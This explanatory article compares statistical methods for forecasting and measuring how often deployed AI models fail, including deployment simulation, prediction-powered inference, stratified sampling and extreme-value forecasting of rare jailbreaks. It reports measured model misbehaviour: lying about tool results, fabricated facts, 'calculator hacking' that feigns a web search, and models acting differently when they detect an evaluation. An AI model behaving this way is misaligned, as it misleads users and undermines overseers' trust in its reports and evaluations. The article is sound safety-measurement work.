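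To show that the model fails in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary self-harm conversations, the evaluator would need about 3,000 of them with no failures. Adding hard prompts or using a better kernel wouldn't help.

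## The case for sampling deployment traffic directly

Deployment is the easiest place to find ordinary conversations in the right proportions. A company with a million deployment transcripts can grade a random sample of them by a fixed rule and count the failures, instead of inferring the failure rate from a benchmark. Because these transcripts come from the target distribution Q, the estimate requires no kernel, no classes and no assumption about how Q differs from P.

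Direct sampling also takes fewer labels. The standard error of the observed failure rate is √(α*(1 − α*)/n), where α* is the true failure rate and n is the number of graded transcripts. At a true rate of 1%, the company would have to grade 9,900 random transcripts to get a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, while class matching with the company's detector would need about 71,000 labelled benchmark items. To keep the standard error at a tenth of the failure rate, direct sampling needs ten times as many labels for each tenfold drop in the rate, while class matching needs about a hundred times as many.

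The obvious drawback is timing, because a model has no deployment transcripts before its release.

### Simulating a deployment before release

Williams and colleagues get around this by having the new model answer old conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic, and keep each message with everything that came before it in the conversation.
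2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze a grader prompt for each kind of failure. The share of simulated replies that the grader marks as failures is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

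In covariate shift terms, this gives every item a weight of 1. It assumes that people will send the new model the same mix of conversations as the old one. The model receives the full text of each conversation, so the evaluator doesn't have to represent it with features that might leave something out. The conversations also rarely look like tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. This matters because models can behave differently in evaluations and in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models all did worse in agent safety evaluations than in comparable production situations.

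Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the GPT-5.4 deployment and about 200,000 each from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments. They excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore cover only part of the use of OpenAI's models.

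### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers' main test was on GPT-5.4, where they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers fixed these forecasts before they looked at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

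Across the 60 combinations of model and category, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

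The planned statistical test reached the same verdict. Simulation was more accurate than repeating the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). A few categories show how the gains and losses cancelled:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
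| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a developer would want to know before release. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search, and the actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

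Simulation did better in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the previous rate as a predictor in 8 of 11. But choosing categories this way favours simulation, because using the previous rate always predicts no change, and a developer can't know in advance which categories will change.

The comparison with OpenAI's hard "Challenging Prompts" is more favourable to simulation. Among the 13 cases where the hard prompts covered the category and the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0.0% and the benchmark therefore gave no prediction. Excluding those three cases, simulation was correct in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Simulation also estimated the rates better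 in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

The experiment shows that simulation predicts direction better than unweighted hard prompts do. It doesn't show how simulation would compare with kernel matching, because neither baseline was a benchmark reweighted to match deployment.

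Simulation can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody has written a grading rule for, which reweighting old grades can't do. These scores don't measure that advantage. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of that model's simulated deployment would have found it before release. However, this is only one example, found in retrospect, and the failure was fairly common.

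### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by measuring three rates for GPT-5.4:

- A is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. This is the forecast.
- B is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from its own deployment, but in the simulated environment.
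- C is the actual rate in production.

The total error is A/C = (A/B) × (B/C). The model and environment are the same in A and B, so A/B is the error from the change in conversations. B/C is the error from the environment.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, then, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 out of the 21. (The two errors sometimes partly cancelled, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both were small.)

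Reweighting can correct only for changes in the mix of conversations. An environment error changes the chance of failure in a given conversation, so no reweighting of the simulated replies will reliably give the right rate. A reweighted benchmark has the same weakness, because running the model on it also requires an environment. Even changes in the mix are hard to correct for before release, because kernel matching needs unlabelled conversations from the new model's deployment and none exist yet. The developer could give more weight to the latest conversations with the old model, and Williams and colleagues suspect that using only recent traffic would have improved their forecasts.

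They think most of the environment error came from generating replies with different software from the one ChatGPT uses, which they have since fixed. Tool calls are harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model that saw one real and one simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

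OpenAI now uses simulation for newer models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of comparison is less sensitive to flaws in the environment that affect both models equally.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company usually can't resample its traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

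This result is surprisingly good, given that the conversations took place with much older models. Kernel mean matching might improve it by reweighting WildChat towards current traffic. Williams and colleagues do not report trying this, and no one else appears to have published an attempt.

The possible gain from reweighting WildChat is limited. Forecasts from WildChat use the same simulated environment as those from production data, so even perfect weights would probably leave an average error near 1.75. The weights would also be far from perfect, because WildChat has few conversations resembling those in which a current model searches the web or edits files, and kernel mean matching can only reweight conversations already in the dataset.

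Uneven weights also make rare failures harder to measure. A failure with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about ten times in 100,000 WildChat conversations. If weighting cut the effective sample size to 10,000, the estimate would be about as noisy as one from a sample with a single failure. Reweighting would make more sense for common failures such as fabricated facts, where the same reduction would still leave the equivalent of about 30 failures.

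A larger public dataset would help, but the latest version of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, includes non-conversational activity. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in the dataset. It used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

### Prediction-powered inference

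Once a model is in use, the company can combine a small random sample of trusted labels with a cheap detector that it runs on everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Let f(x) be 1 if the detector flags transcript x and 0 otherwise. The company runs the detector on all N transcripts z₁, …, z_N, and has careful graders label a random sample x₁, …, x_n. The estimated failure rate is

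α̂ = (1/N) Σ f(z_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)).

The first term is the share of all transcripts that the detector flags, which is 5.85% in the running example. The second term corrects it by the average difference between the true label and the detector's label. If the graders find 108 failures among 10,000 random transcripts, and the detector flags 600 of the same 10,000, the correction is 1.08% − 6.00% = −4.92%. The estimate is 5.85% − 4.92% = 0.93%.

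This method needs no shift assumption, because the labels come from deployment traffic. On average, the first term is the flagged share in deployment and the second is the failure rate minus that same share, so the flagged share cancels out. A bad detector makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The cancellation would fail if the company used its old benchmark for the second term. Half of the benchmark's transcripts are failures and the detector flags 47.5% of all transcripts there, so the correction would be +2.5 percentage points and the estimate 8.35%.

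When failures are rare, the simple formula can be less precise than using no detector, because false alarms add more noise than correct flags remove. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) works out how many labels each version of the formula needs. For a yes-or-no detector and a large N, the simple formula's variance is approximately Var(y − f)/n. For the company's detector, which raises about five false alarms for every failure it catches, that is 4.9 times the variance of a plain count.

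The tuned version, called PPI++, starts from the plain count and uses the detector only to adjust it:

α̂ = (1/n) Σ y_i + λ · [(1/N) Σ f(z_j) − (1/n) Σ f(x_i)].

The best λ is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), slightly reduced when n isn't tiny compared with N. Here it is about 0.15. The detector flags 6.00% of the graded sample but only 5.85% of all transcripts, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many failures. The estimate therefore falls from 1.08% to 1.08% − 0.15 × (6.00% − 5.85%) = 1.06%.

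Chen, Guo and Li show that the tuned version reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the detector's verdicts and the true labels. They also show that no other method can do better in large samples if the graded transcripts are a simple random sample. The company's detector has a squared correlation of only 0.13, so the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 points falls from 9,900 to about 8,600. The alternative detector from earlier, which catches 60% of failures but flags only 0.1% of successes, has a squared correlation of 0.51 and would reduce the number to about 4,900.

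*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting search queries for an online shop, with 100 human-labelled queries and about 8,400 that only a language model had judged. A later test on live traffic confirmed the choice. One hundred labels were enough because the measured quantity, the share of relevant search results, was around 60%. At a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

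### Choosing which transcripts to grade

The same detector is far more useful if the company runs it first and then decides what to grade. In stratified sampling, the company divides the transcripts into groups, grades a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of traffic:

α̂ = W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the shares of flagged and unflagged transcripts and ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are the failure rates in the two samples. These weights do the same job as those in kernel mean matching, except that the company knows them exactly because it chose the sampling rates itself.

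For the company, flagged transcripts make up 5.85% of the total (W₁), and 15.4% of them are failures. Unflagged transcripts make up the other 94.15% (W₂), and about 0.11% of them are failures. The variance is smallest when the number graded in each group is proportional to W√(ȳ(1 − ȳ)). A standard error of 0.1 percentage points then requires grading about 1,100 flagged transcripts and 1,600 unflagged ones, or 2,700 in total. Each graded flagged transcript represents about 53 flagged transcripts, and each graded unflagged one represents about 590 unflagged transcripts.

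| Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 points at a 1% failure rate | Detector that flags 90% of failures and 5% of successes | Detector that flags 60% of failures and 0.1% of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count in a random sample | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple version | 51,000 | 5,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | 8,600 | 4,900 |
| Stratified sampling | 2,700 | 4,300 |

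Stratified sampling works better with a detector that catches more failures, whereas class matching and prediction-powered inference work better with one that raises fewer false alarms. False alarms do little harm in stratified sampling because someone grades a sample of them. Missed failures do more harm because they're scattered among nearly a million unflagged transcripts.

The company shouldn't take the figure of 2,700 too literally. It would expect to find only one or two failures among its 1,600 unflagged transcripts, with an 18% chance of finding none. In that case it would underestimate the failure rate by about 0.1 percentage points and see no sign of the error. Grading more unflagged transcripts than the formula gives is a sensible precaution.

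Grading only the suspicious transcripts would be worse still. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a website chooses which pairs of language models people compare. The paper weights each human judgement by one over the probability that the site would choose that pair, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. It also proves that the site has to keep choosing some pairs at random unless the automated judge is perfect. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes LASER, a system that uses simple classifiers to pick out the most valuable conversations for evaluation. A system like this can find failures efficiently, but to estimate a failure rate the company also needs to know how likely it was to pick each conversation.

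### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures matter even if they are far rarer than 1%. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

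Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for future versions of their method. It reduces the number of labels needed, but with the company's detector it still takes more than a quarter as many as a plain count. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, a standard error of a tenth of the rate would take about 2.7 million labels instead of 10 million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead use the chance that a prompt will produce a harmful reply, which may be small but above zero even when the model has just answered that prompt safely. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest values in a much larger deployment.

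The calculation starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts with a score above ψ eventually falls exponentially, so that

log(share of prompts above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, p is at least 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of prompts and at least 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Because the line is straight in ψ, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in scale. It would be 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000, which gives a p of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which gives about 1.7%. The method would therefore predict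 a noticeable risk in deployment even though the model probably never failed in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the others were very far off, and the average error on a log scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

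Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* why the forecasts are more often too high than too low. For nearly any realistic sample sizes, extending a line fitted to only a few of the highest scores overestimates the maximum on average. The shape of the tail can add to this bias or partly offset it. The dangerous case is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. If one prompt in 5,000 uses a particularly effective jailbreak, a test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts will contain about 20. If the test contains none, the line carries no information about the jailbreak, and the forecast can be far too low.

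Schwarzer and Niekum also examined WildChat conversations and found that the tails of four scores had very different shapes, which changed with sample size, so no single correction would work for every kind of failure. They propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, and have tried this in a password-guarding game and a small simulated maze.

Measuring the elicitation probabilities also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a probability of about one in 100,000 for a single prompt can take about a million replies. Their method needs fewer because it pauses the model partway through its replies, copies the ones that look more likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the weights so the estimate stays unbiased.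 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding estimates from another sampling method into the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

None of this avoids the problem of unrepresentative prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, so they too need real traffic or a reweighted substitute. Their method also mainly estimates how bad the worst prompt will be, or whether a failure will happen at all, rather than how often the model fails.

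### When direct sampling isn't possible

Defenders of reweighting can accept all of this and point out that many evaluators have no traffic to sample. An outside auditor depends on what the developer shares, and companies rarely share private conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analysed logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot but couldn't release them, so it repeated the analysis on WildChat. A developer launching its first product or a new kind of agent has no relevant traffic either.

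Kernel matching needs the average features of deployment conversations, which an auditor can't compute without access to those conversations. A developer could provide the averages without releasing any conversations, since both kernel methods use deployment data only through averages. With 1,000 random Fourier features, the average of a million conversations is a list of 1,000 numbers, and replacing one conversation would move that average by at most two millionths. An auditor could then weight WildChat, or a private benchmark, to match the list. They would have to trust the developer to compute the averages correctly, and they would need access to the model that the developer used to turn text into vectors.

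Privacy rules can also stop a developer from grading its own traffic. OpenAI's simulations, for instance, left out business customers. If a contract lets the developer compute statistics on a customer's conversations but not read or grade them, reweighting graded consumer chats may be the only way to estimate that customer's failure rate. The estimate would depend on the covariate shift assumption and could be badly wrong if business customers use system prompts and documents that consumers don't.

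The effort of labelling is a weaker argument against sampling deployment traffic than it seems. For many failures, a language model does the grading, as in OpenAI's experiments, so grading another thousand transcripts takes only computing time. Where human experts have to do the grading, 9,900 transcripts would take about 1,650 hours at ten minutes each. But the benchmark needs labels too, and class matching needs about seven times as many as a plain count to reach the same standard error.

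The one advantage of the benchmark's labels is that the company can in principle reuse them every month, whereas a random sample of traffic measures only the month it came from. Class matching needs 71,000 benchmark labels and random sampling needs 9,900 new labels a month, so class matching would require fewer labels in total after a little over seven months. Compared with stratified sampling, which needs 2,700 a month, it would take more than two years. Throughout that time, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to stay within about a tenth of a percentage point of its value on the benchmark, and the company could confirm that only by grading new transcripts.
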